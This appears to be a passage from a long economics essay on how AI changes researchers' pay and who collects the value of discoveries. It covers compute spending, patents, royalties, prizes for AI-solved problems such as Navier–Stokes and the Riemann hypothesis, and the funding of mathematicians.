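| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142m | $38m | $48m | 25% |
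| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183m | $9m | $72m | 28% |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' own filings. The Anthropic figures are rougher because they rely on press reports and the staff figure includes other costs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI also spent about $4 billion on compute for users and $1 billion on staff between August and December 2025.

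A large part of the money spent on compute goes to other technology companies. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of the $34 billion in costs in OpenAI's accounts went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and also an investor.

These companies resemble the imaginary institute whose budget doubled while all the new money was spent on compute. Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Its staff costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023, but about 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. So far, the argument about cost is right about researchers' share in this field, but it would have been wrong to infer job losses from it.

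### What the elasticity of substitution measures

A falling share for staff doesn't prove that compute is replacing them. Whether it is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Daley had to assume. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, the company uses σ% more compute per researcher.

Suppose a company spends equal amounts on researchers and compute, and the price of compute then halves while pay stays the same.

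| σ | Compute per researcher | Staff share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 59% |
| 1 | twice as much | 50% |
| 2.58 | 6 times as much | 25% |

Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is above 1, and complements if it is below 1. At σ = 0 the company needs them in a fixed ratio, like cars and steering wheels, so cheaper compute only lowers its bill for compute.

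### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research. They wanted to know whether AI that improves itself could keep speeding up without more compute. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. They then fitted this equation:

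ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute)

The result was σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. But raw compute may be the wrong measure, because as models grow, a company has to test its ideas on larger models to learn whether they work at full scale. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its newest models, and got σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

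The two versions differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the newest model needs a hundred times as much of it, a large experiment costs ten times more. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, which is how buyers treat a substitute. When the same money is counted as spending on large experiments, its share grew as experiments became more expensive relative to pay, which is how buyers treat a complement.

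Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first uses better data, but there is good reason to doubt its estimate of 2.58. If it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate so much. The first estimate also depends heavily on how one calculates the price of compute, and one alternative lowers it to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements. The second estimate stays near or below zero in all their checks.

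However, the second version depends heavily on a guess about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data. The estimate of σ would be unaffected if the true ratio was different but constant, but could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The ratio also looks doubtful, since Epoch AI finds that final training runs use only a minority of R&D compute.

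Even a perfect estimate from these years wouldn't show what will happen to people. Whitfill and Wu assume that humans did all the thinking before 2025, and Whitfill acknowledges that σ might change over time. More importantly, designing and interpreting experiments may not require a human. If AI supplies the thinking cheaply and large experiments stay scarce, whoever owns the chips will benefit from the complementarity between the two.

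### Do researchers complement compute?

One explanation for high pay is that a good researcher is worth more when there is more compute to direct. Suppose a researcher's choice of experiments makes research compute 1% more productive. That saves $1 million a year at a company that spends $100 million on such compute, while the same improvement saves $90 million at OpenAI's projected level of spending for 2025.

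If this explanation is right, pay should rise with research compute and stop rising when compute does. The difference in pay growth between companies and universities fits this well. Top pay more than tripled in the companies, which have the compute, but rose by only 30% in universities. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Whitfill and Wu's second version supports the explanation less than it seems to. In their data, staff numbers grew while the number of large experiments stayed the same, so there were fewer experiments per researcher, and that alone should have reduced what an extra researcher added. Pay could rise only if progress became more valuable or researchers became more productive. In some well-defined problems, AI can already choose experiments better than experts. Where that is true, the $90 million will go to people only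 if AI companies don't use their own AI to make those choices.

### Are companies paying to win a race?

A company may also pay researchers more to get a better model sooner. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue had reached $80 billion a year by October 2026, or about $6.7 billion a month. If a better model raised such a company's revenue by 5%, getting it a month earlier would bring in about $330 million, more than Deitke's whole package. Some of that revenue would otherwise have gone to rivals, so a researcher can be worth more to one company than to the industry as a whole.

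Meta's behaviour in 2025 fits this explanation best. Fortune attributes its offers to the need to catch up after its Llama 4 model got a lukewarm reception, and reports that Zuckerberg kept a "literal list" of people to recruit. Many of them worked at OpenAI, which suggests that Meta was also paying for knowledge of a rival's methods, though it may have recruited there only because OpenAI had many skilled researchers. Deitke came from a small start-up, so that offer is easier to explain by Meta's hurry to catch up than by a wish to learn a rival's methods.

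If racing explains high pay, the largest offers should come from companies that have fallen behind, and pay should drop if the companies agree to slow down. Such an agreement doesn't seem close. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

### Is the high pay temporary?

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan works, the work that researchers are now paid well to do will end the shortage of researchers like them.

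*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this process. As in Jones's model, research tasks complement each other, but the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. If people alone can do 20% of the tasks, and each 1% of technological progress cuts that share by 1%, it falls to 10% once technology has doubled. The remaining human tasks can pay very well until AI takes them over too. But the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this compute as a separate possible bottleneck, which could slow the process however many AI researchers a company runs.

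An ordinary shortage should ease as more people enter the field, but so far top pay has risen even though the share of new AI PhDs who went into companies grew from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. Automation could end the shortage much faster. Meta offered Deitke up to 40% of the money in the first year, which would make sense if it thought such skills would soon lose value, but also if it was in a hurry.

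The explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions:

| What happens next | Researchers complement compute | Companies are racing | The shortage is temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute grows, but AI gets no better at research | Pay rises | Pay stays high | Pay eases as more people enter |
| AI directs experiments as well as the best staff | Pay falls, as AI directs the compute | Pay falls, except for valuable secrets | Pay falls abruptly |
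| Companies agree to slow down | Pay holds up if compute budgets do | Pay falls | High pay lasts longer |

At present, the race between AI companies best explains the few enormous offers, and growing compute best explains why top pay rose so much more in companies than in universities. The evidence doesn't yet show how long either will last. The most informative figure will be pay at the companies whose models are best at directing experiments, counted separately from gains on shares granted earlier.

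## Who owns the results and collects their value

Most of the wealth of Anthropic's early employees comes from their shares rather than their pay. Research in general also earns people money through both pay and ownership. A chemist who develops a new coating for aircraft earns a salary whether or not anyone buys the coating, while the company that owns the patent earns something only if the coating sells. If AI does the research, the salary may disappear, but someone will still own the discoveries.

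### How much of the value an owner keeps

Suppose the coating saves airlines $100 million a year in fuel. If the chemical company can charge them $30 million a year for it, the airlines and their passengers keep the other $70 million. Appropriability is the share of a discovery's value that those who make or own it can collect, in this case 30%. A patent raises it by keeping competitors out, and secrecy or a long head start can do the same. Appropriability affects researchers' pay because a company has no reason to spend more on research than it expects to collect from the results, however useful they are to everyone else.

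Across the economy as a whole, innovators seem to keep very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus examined productivity and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Profits hardly grew with productivity, which suggests that most of the gains went to others. Nordhaus estimated that innovators collect about 7% of the value at first, and that these profits fade by about 20% a year as competitors catch up. Over the whole life of an innovation, they keep about 2.2%. Nearly all the rest goes to consumers through lower prices.

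A simple case shows how 7% turns into 2.2%. If an innovation is worth the same amount to society every year, and a dollar next year counts for 9% less than a dollar now, then

share kept = 7% × 9% ÷ (9% + 20%) = 2.2%

If AI helped competitors copy innovations so quickly that the profits faded by 50% a year, the innovators' share of the value would fall to 1.1%. That might not discourage companies from innovating, because AI would also make the research cheaper.

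Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment, so the 2.2% leaves out the income that companies need to cover their costs, including researchers' wages. It is also an average, and the owner of a patented drug usually keeps a far larger share of the value than a shop that invents a better way to stack shelves.

### What inventors and their colleagues receive

A company with a valuable patent shares some of the income with its staff. *Who Profits from Patents?*, by Kline, Petkova and colleagues, linked American patent applications from roughly 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of firms and workers. All the firms were first-time applicants, and the median firm had 17 workers. The study compared firms whose application the patent office initially allowed with firms whose application it initially rejected in the same year and technical area. The two groups had been developing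 similarly before the decision, so later differences are probably due to the patent.

For patent applications in the top fifth by predicted value, approval raised a firm's surplus (wages plus earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker per year and average pay by about $3,700. Workers received roughly 30 cents of every extra dollar of surplus. Patents with a low predicted value made no detectable difference to either surplus or pay.

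Nearly all of this went to people who already worked at the firm. Those who were there in the year of the application and stayed received about 61 cents per dollar of surplus, or 48 cents excluding anyone ever named as an inventor. New employees' starting pay didn't detectably rise.

Kline and colleagues explain the extra pay by saying that experienced staff are expensive to replace. They put the cost of replacing one at about a new employee's annual pay, and estimate that staff receive 73% of that cost as extra pay. This extra pay is rent, and AI could reduce it even for people who keep their jobs. If replacing a laboratory's senior engineer costs $80,000, mostly because a successor needs months to learn how everything works, the engineer's extra pay at 73% is $58,400. If an AI system that has read all the laboratory's records can teach a successor quickly enough to cut the cost to $20,000,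 the extra pay drops to $14,600. Nobody has tested whether the percentage would stay the same.

Inventors get a small part of the gains. In *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2018) matched Finnish men in companies that applied for a patent with similar men in companies without inventors, and compared how the two groups' pay changed over time.

| Group | Rise in pay after the application | Share of the total gain |
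|---|---|---|
| Inventors | 5% | 7.9% |
| Entrepreneurs who own at least half the company | 28% | 44.6% |
| White-collar workers | 2% | 21.8% |
| Blue-collar workers | 2% | 25.7% |

Blue-collar workers as a group gained more than inventors because there are many more of them. The figure for entrepreneurs is the least certain. When Aghion and colleagues dropped firms with no recorded number of employees, most of them small, the estimated increase fell to 13% and was no longer statistically significant. The table also excludes outside shareholders, so the inventors' share of everything the patents earned must be less than 7.9%.

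On this evidence, employed inventors depend mainly on their salaries. If AI replaces them, they lose their salaries and have little income from past inventions.

### Who could collect when AI does the work

Suppose a research result is worth $200,000 to a company that makes solar panels. A team of people would produce it for $100,000, and an AI system can produce it with $1,000 of compute. If the company uses AI, there is $199,000 to divide, and who gets it depends on who has no close competitor. The table shows the most that each party could get.

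| Situation | AI supplier | Data owner | Panel maker | Buyers of panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one AI supplier | $99,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Several equally good AI suppliers | $0 | $0 | $199,000 | $0 |
| Several AI suppliers, and rival panel makers get the same result | $0 | $0 | $0 | $199,000 |
| Several AI suppliers, but one company owns data they all need | $0 | $199,000 | $0 | $0 |

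A lone AI supplier can't charge more than $100,000, because above that price the panel maker would go back to hiring people. That limit holds only as long as the people are available. If the research teams break up after years without work, the supplier could charge up to $200,000. Panel makers therefore have some reason to keep human researchers employed, but each would prefer that a competitor paid for it.

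The value could also go to the owner of a laboratory, a factory or a hospital network. David Teece explained why such owners often do well in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). When an idea is easy to copy, the money tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it. The British music and electronics company EMI developed the CT scanner, but within six years it had lost its lead in the American market to companies with more experience of selling and servicing medical equipment, and two years later it left the business. If AI makes good ideas plentiful, owners of laboratories and distribution networks should be in an even stronger position.

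Researchers receive nothing in any row of the table. To get a share, they would have to own something scarce. An ecologist with thirty years of measurements from one forest has data that no AI can produce, but the ecologist's university may own the data, and many public funders require researchers to publish their data.

### How much AI companies can charge

The tests in theoretical physics give a rough idea of how much competition limits the price of AI. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at $2.33 per attempt. Suppose a customer spends an hour at $100 checking each answer and cares only about the total cost per correct answer. OpenAI could have raised its price until the customer's next best option became cheaper:

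| Customer's next best option | Highest price OpenAI could charge per attempt |
|---|---|
| A specialist, at $800 a problem | $684 |
| DeepSeek's model, which solved 27 problems | $83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 | $12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, if Anthropic gave it away | $6.50 |

Without rivals, OpenAI could charge $684, because ($684 + $100) ÷ 0.98 is $800. One close rival would lower that to $12, and the customer would keep the difference. The actual price was even lower, probably because OpenAI competes for market share and sets its prices with customers other than physicists in mind.

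DeepSeek has released many of its models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Any data centre can offer the same model, so its price should fall towards the cost of compute. Customers also keep access to the model if its maker raises prices or goes out of business. But a free model that is often wrong does little to limit the price of a better one. In the physics example, OpenAI could charge 35 times its actual price even with DeepSeek's model available.

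A company has the most market power when only its model can do the work. Five models attempted the 68 open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any. A customer who badly wanted one of those proofs had to rely on the company that sells Astra, at least until another company's model caught up.

An AI company can also avoid competing on the price of tokens by doing the research itself. OpenAI and Anthropic obtained their most famous mathematical results with models they hadn't released. A company that did its own chemistry research could patent and sell the compounds it discovered, but it would need laboratories and would have to pay for the failures.

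### OpenAI's proposal to take a share

In early 2026, OpenAI suggested that it might take a share of the value of its customers' discoveries, an arrangement between selling tokens and doing its own research. The price of a token does not depend on what a customer discovers with it. At Davos, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described "value sharing" in which OpenAI might, for example, take a licence to a drug that a customer discovers with its technology, according to The Information. On 3 February, the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and then "get some royalty" from its discoveries. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) adds that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

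Whether a drug company should accept depends on how much AI it would otherwise have to pay for. Suppose a drug has a 6% chance of reaching the market, would get there in ten years, and would then have sales of $500 million a year for ten years. A 2% royalty would pay $10 million a year if the drug succeeded. Adjusted for the risk of failure and discounted at 10% a year, the royalty is worth about $1.4 million today.

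If the AI for the project costs $50,000, the drug company should pay for it outright, because a royalty worth the same amount would be only 0.07%. If the AI costs $5 million, OpenAI would need a 7% royalty to break even, and a small company with little cash might agree to that.

Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, argues that OpenAI's contribution is too small to earn a royalty. AI can suggest plenty of candidate drugs, and these do better than others in Phase 1 trials. But they are no more likely to be approved, and the trials are the expensive step. Albergotti compares the proposal to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in return for a share of his next book.

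Comparing AI to Word understates what AI contributes, because Word doesn't suggest plots. But even an indispensable contribution earns a royalty only if the buyer can't easily get it elsewhere. King couldn't write at night without electricity, yet the power company charges by the kilowatt-hour rather than taking a share of his book sales. The strongest objection to OpenAI's idea is therefore that a drug company can use Anthropic's or Google's models, or an open-weight one, and pay by the token.

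The proposal would look better if only one company had an AI system that could predict which drugs would fail in trials. Suppose the system helped the drug company find candidates with a 15% chance of success instead of 6%. If successful drugs sold as much as before, the present value of each candidate's expected sales would rise by about $107 million, and a 2% royalty would look cheap.

Altman says AI-driven science may need so much capital that OpenAI would sometimes act as an investor. This is a reasonable case for a royalty, but OpenAI would then earn it by taking a financial risk, as any other investor could. Large drug companies already pay for the results of AI-driven research. Albergotti notes that Pfizer, Sanofi and AstraZeneca have signed major deals with Chinese biotech firms that use AI to find drugs.

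### When nobody can own the result

A royalty on a discovery usually requires a patent, and an American patent requires a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for two patents that named an AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that handles patent cases ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

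The ruling left open how to treat inventions people make with the help of AI. The US Patent and Trademark Office addressed this in guidance from November 2025, which replaced its 2024 guidance. The office regards AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the same test as for any other invention. A person must have formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention.

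This test is hard to apply when AI does most of the thinking. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a protein, the system returns a complete structure, and the chemist makes and tests the molecule. Setting the goal has never been enough to make someone an inventor, and it is unclear whether the chemist becomes one by recognising that the molecule works. Examiners normally accept the inventors named on an application, so the chemist's company would probably get its patent. But the guidance doesn't bind the courts, and a competitor could argue years later that no human had conceived the molecule.

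Losing the patent would cost a drug company a lot of money, but the company would still have some protection from competition. In the United States, a new small-molecule drug gets five years of protection from generic copies after approval even without a patent, and a biological drug gets twelve. For a small-molecule drug with sales of $500 million a year, having only those five years instead of twelve years under a patent would cut protected sales from $6 billion to $2.5 billion. Patients would get cheap copies sooner, but some drugs would no longer be worth testing. A manufacturer that can't patent a process can instead keep it secret.

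The need for a human inventor doesn't give researchers much bargaining power. One person may be enough for a project that used to employ ten, and employees usually sign their inventions over to their employer in advance. German law entitles employees to reasonable compensation for inventions their employer claims, but most American researchers have no such right.

In mathematics, who invented something hardly affects income, because nobody can patent a theorem. Anyone may use it for free, whether a person or a machine proved it. Mathematicians can collect almost none of the value of their theorems, so they have had to live on salaries and occasionally prizes.

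### Payments for what researchers already know

AI companies also pay for past research when they license books and articles to train their models. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, expected to earn over $75 million from such deals in 2024, and its competitor Wiley expected $44 million, according to *The Bookseller*. Informa's $75 million is about 0.15% of what American universities spend on research wages in a year.

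How much of a licence fee reaches authors depends on their contracts. Journal authors usually transfer copyright to the publisher and receive no royalties, so they get nothing from a licence. Book authors usually get a share. In late 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors $2,500 per book, half of the fee for a three-year licence, and allowed them to refuse.

The largest known payment came in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 per book, before lawyers' fees and the publishers' share. The judge had already ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought legally was fair use, which requires no permission. If other courts agree, an AI company could train on all of a scholar's books by buying one copy of each.

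Even where AI companies need a licence, a single author has little bargaining power. Removing any one book from the 500,000 used to train a model would hardly make the model worse, so an author who negotiates alone can ask only for the little that one book adds. Because losing all the books would make the model much worse, authors could ask for much more by negotiating together, if they could stop enough of their colleagues from selling separately.

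Experts can earn more per hour by teaching models directly. Mercor hires specialists to write tasks and grade answers for AI companies. In October 2025, *TechCrunch* reported that it had over 30,000 of them and paid them about $85 an hour on average, for a total of more than $1.5 million a day. A postdoc on $70,000 a year earns about $35 an hour. But $1.5 million a day averages about $50 per person, or a little over half an hour's work, so it must be a side job for most of them.

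The experts are paid once for what they teach, but the AI company can use it in every copy of the model. The experts are also selling the knowledge that makes them expensive to replace. In the study by Kline and colleagues, experienced workers earned extra pay because they were expensive to replace. A physicist might understand this and still take the work, because Mercor can ask another physicist, and the one who refused would then face the same competition from AI without earning the $85 an hour.

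### Prizes for problems that AI has solved

A prize pays for a result, whatever it cost to produce, so it should be the easiest research money for a machine's owner to collect. The seven Millennium Prize Problems are a test of this. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for each in 2000, and AI has now solved two. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations that describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

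Nobody has received either prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute was still discussing who should get the money for the Riemann hypothesis and that the rules date from before AI, according to *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper 부산일보.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, requires a solution to appear in a suitable refereed publication. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution, before the institute can award a prize. It therefore can't award either prize before late 2028, even though computers have already checked both proofs.

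The rules don't mention AI. The institute may give a prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or withhold it, for instance if it can't decide who deserves the credit. The mention of heirs suggests that the drafters had humans in mind, though in American law a "person" can also be a company. The institute can change the rules as it likes.

Another clause could send prize money to people who never worked with the AI. The institute gives special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier, and it may include whoever published them in the award. An AI proof could easily depend on such insights. If the institute used this clause, the prize would be one of the few payments researchers receive because an AI built on their ideas. Licences for training data, by contrast, pay publishers for text, regardless of how important the ideas in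 it turn out to be.

In 2010, Grigori Perelman turned down the only Millennium Prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had used in his proof, deserved as much credit. The institute later used the money to fund a position for young mathematicians in Paris, and it could do something similar if an AI company refused a prize.

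OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to seek the Navier–Stokes prize, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. That doesn't settle who gets the prize, because the Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't accept submissions and decides for itself which solutions to consider. OpenAI also gives up little by not seeking the $1 million. The search cost that much if each of its 10,000 agents used $100 of compute, and the publicity is probably worth more.

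In its latest statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't say who will get the prize money. It calls the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance", but expects a long struggle to reach "rigorous human understanding" of the proof. It says the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. The Fields medallist James Maynard told the BBC he found it a little disappointing that no human yet fully understands the proof.

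If the institute insists that a proof be understood as well as correct, mathematicians would have to study it and explain it to each other before anyone could receive the $1 million. Under the current rules, the people who do this work would get none of the prize unless the institute decided to count them among the solvers.

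## Research funded for reasons other than its results

If the Clay Mathematics Institute withholds a prize until people understand the proof, it will be paying for that understanding as well as the answer. If universities, governments and other foundations also want more than answers, the premise that funders buy research only for its results is false for them, and a cheap proof from an AI system won't give them everything they want.

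### How scholars earned a living before research universities

In *Math after AI*, on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a short history of how scholars made a living. For centuries, mathematicians and scientists typically depended on rulers and nobles for money. Archimedes advised King Hiero II, the Abbasid caliphs supported al-Khwarizmi, and the Medici supported Galileo. Medieval universities mainly taught, and states paid people for pure research only from the seventeenth century onwards, through royal academies and research universities. Other scholars supported themselves. Fermat practised law, Newton worked at the Royal Mint, Lavoisier collected taxes, and Darwin was rich.

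Employers who seemed to pay for results may have wanted something else, such as a way to identify skilled people. In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels, so they kept methods such as the solution of the cubic equation secret. Their employers presumably had little use for cubic equations, but a duel showed them who was the better mathematician.

Barak concludes that the way mathematicians are paid can change again. That is true, but patrons supported few people, and several of the day jobs that supported others, such as law and examining patents, are intellectual work that AI can increasingly do. The history shows that mathematics can survive without many salaried mathematicians, but this does little to help people who need a salary.

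A modern university pays professors' salaries and largely leaves it to other scholars to judge their work. Tenured professors have very little oversight from their employer, so the university doesn't look much like a buyer who compares prices. But other scholars judge mainly by publications, so results still decide who gets the job. Collas (2026) complains in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that institutions fund mathematicians as if theorems were the product and use teaching as the justification, while nobody pays directly for understanding. In practice, funders could therefore still act like buyers who compare prices, even if hardly any funder of mathematics cares about theorems for their own sake.

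### Are mathematicians too cheap to replace?

Noah Smith expects mathematicians to keep their jobs even if AI can do everything they do today. In Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, Smith estimates that academic mathematicians in the United States together earn "maybe $4-5 billion" a year, about what Americans spend on Halloween candy. Most are employed mainly to teach, and most frontier research in mathematics has little economic use. Smith infers that society already pays mathematicians because it values human understanding of mathematics, and that a richer society will keep paying them.

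Much of that money pays for teaching. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, estimates that American universities employ roughly 8,000 research mathematicians. If each costs $150,000 a year, they cost $1.2 billion, and around $3 billion of Smith's total goes to other people, who mostly teach.

Demand for teaching protects courses better than it protects professors' jobs. Suppose a department has 40 professors who each teach three courses a year and spend the rest of their time on research. If the university stops paying for research and asks for six courses each, 20 professors can teach the same 120 courses. AI may reduce the demand for teaching too. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, cites a Harvard postdoc who has seen far fewer students at office hours and received fewer requests for tutoring. But Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the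 Future*, point out that students have long had excellent free lectures online, yet universities still teach in person.

Smith's inference about understanding is also doubtful, because governments may pay for mathematics in the hope that it will prove useful later. Barak recalls that in 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought number theory had no use in war. It later became the basis of public-key cryptography. A government that funds number theory for this reason wants results, and might accept them from a machine. Barak replies that nobody could tell for decades whether machines alone were producing equally useful mathematics, so it would be unwise to remove the people now. This is a good reason to keep some mathematicians, but not necessarily 8,000.

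Some governments value trained mathematicians more than the theorems they prove. Collas quotes a 2019 report by two Japanese ministries that named the country's top three scientific priorities as "mathematics, mathematics, and mathematics". The ministries observed that companies competing in AI needed people with more advanced knowledge of mathematics. An AI that proves theorems doesn't supply those people, although companies could need fewer of them if they also used AI for their mathematics.

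### Why a cheap budget is easy to cut

Smith compares mathematicians' pay with the whole economy, but a dean filling a post compares it with the cost of another post. To the dean, $150,000 is a lot of money. A small profession also has few voters and allies, so a government can cut its funding without much resistance. Federal economists are cheap too, but that didn't protect them from spending cuts.

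Bessis, a former research mathematician who founded a machine-learning company, predicts that students will leave mathematics and "Money will dry up". Braverman is less worried about money. In Braverman's experience, critics outside the field rarely complain seriously that mathematicians waste public funds, and mathematicians themselves are the ones who fall for the idea. Outside critics may start to complain more seriously now that AI costs so much less than a mathematician.

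Etingof and Gerovitch expect two things to slow any cuts. Educational institutions change slowly, and donors have endowed a noticeable share of positions specifically for mathematics, so universities generally can't use that money for anything else. But endowed professorships usually go to people with established reputations. They don't protect postdocs on short contracts, so a department could lose most of its young researchers even if every endowed chair stayed filled.

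### Theorems as a stand-in for understanding

If funders want understanding, they need a way to tell who has it. Bessis argues that theorems served this purpose. Proving theorems is so hard for people that they usually have to invent new concepts first, so a proof of a famous conjecture was good evidence that its author had understood something new. Mathematicians could therefore reward people for theorems and get new concepts as well.

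Bessis's own career is an example. Bessis judged two definitions in an unsubmitted manuscript to be much better work than any of the theorems. One of them became a key ingredient in a solution to a well-known problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, and that solution made Bessis's reputation. Bessis was rewarded for the theorem rather than the definition, but this didn't matter because the same person had produced both.

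AI can prove a theorem without producing concepts that people can use. In early 2026, the start-up Math Inc produced a 200,000-line, computer-checked version of Maryna Viazovska's results on how to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers who maintain Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, had been working on the same results for years, and they were angry. They had meant to build their version from general pieces that other people could reuse. Because Math Inc had finished first, anyone who wanted to make its proof readable would get little credit for the work.

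In April 2026, Bessis imagined that within a year an AI company would prove the Riemann hypothesis in two million lines of Lean, and that mathematicians would look like sore losers when they objected that nobody understood the proof. Bessis didn't expect exactly that. The proof came seven months later, along with the complaint that no human fully understands it.

The computational biologist Lior Pachter doubts that understanding was ever mathematicians' main goal. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal wrote in an open letter that AI companies' goals conflict with "conceptual understanding and insight". Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees but argues that the mathematical community's goals conflict with them too. In Pachter's view, the community hasn't taken much care of its students and ideas. Bessis, who has described a profession that gives "zero points"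 for definitions, would accept part of this. Funders can hardly be expected to pay for understanding while departments promote people for theorems.

### Hiring people for what they understand

Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, want mathematics departments to base hiring on "intellectual agency", by which they mean deep knowledge, judgement, independent vision and the ability to communicate. They call the present system an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to be first and use the credit to get jobs. Under their proposal, hiring committees would rely much more on talks, interviews and long mathematical conversations. Letters of recommendation would still count if the writer knew the candidate well.

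In a shorter version for the blog Proofs and Prompts, they add that a theorem proved with a lot of AI help should count as much as one proved with none. A doctoral thesis wouldn't need to contain the first proof of anything, because its originality could lie in a question or a synthesis. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) proposes similar criteria and jokingly calls them the "Hiring Value Theorem", which the community can test by looking at who gets jobs.

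These proposals address some young mathematicians' worry that committees can no longer recognise talent from papers, but talking to every applicant is expensive. If three professors talk to each of 300 applicants for an hour, they spend 900 hours in total, worth $90,000 at $100 an hour. A committee would have to draw up a shortlist first, and without papers to go on, it might well choose graduates of famous universities. Bessis dislikes the obsession with theorems but concedes that it helped mathematicians guard against nepotism.

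Better hiring also does not create more posts. It would help a department find the best person to interpret AI's proofs, but only if someone had agreed to fund the post.

### Which other fields the defence covers

Saunders (2026) asks in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* whether mathematicians have just discovered that they are humanists. The comparison is good, since historians and philosophers also need little equipment, teach many students and study things that people consider worth understanding for their own sake. But it isn't very reassuring, because many humanities departments have been losing students for over a decade.

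The defence doesn't cover a chemist at a drug company, whose employer wants the compound. Even if it covered everyone at American universities, it would apply to only about a tenth of the country's R&D pay ($51.5 billion of $520 billion). That $51.5 billion is still more than ten times Smith's figure for mathematicians. Researchers in each field can argue that their pay is negligible, but a government that accepted the argument from all of them would face a large bill.

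A more widely applicable defence of paying human researchers is that it preserves expertise. Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a city maintains because it can't train firefighters after a fire has started. Expertise takes years to acquire and is lost without use, and nobody knows which kind will be needed. On this view, a funder should pay people to do research even when AI could get the same results for less. If funders agreed, their spending on human researchers would be a clear exception to the premise that they buy results.

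Braverman applies the idea to the control of AI, arguing that people can't govern machines that do most of the thinking if everyone trusts the output, so society needs mathematically trained people throughout industry and government. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, extends this to every industry, arguing that humans have to stay capable enough to keep control because no species has ever handed control to a less capable one. Loh concludes that there won't be enough people for all the jobs this creates. Brune and van Erven (2026), in the draft Dutch strategy *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, likewise propose that humans remain responsible for understanding results and vouching for them.

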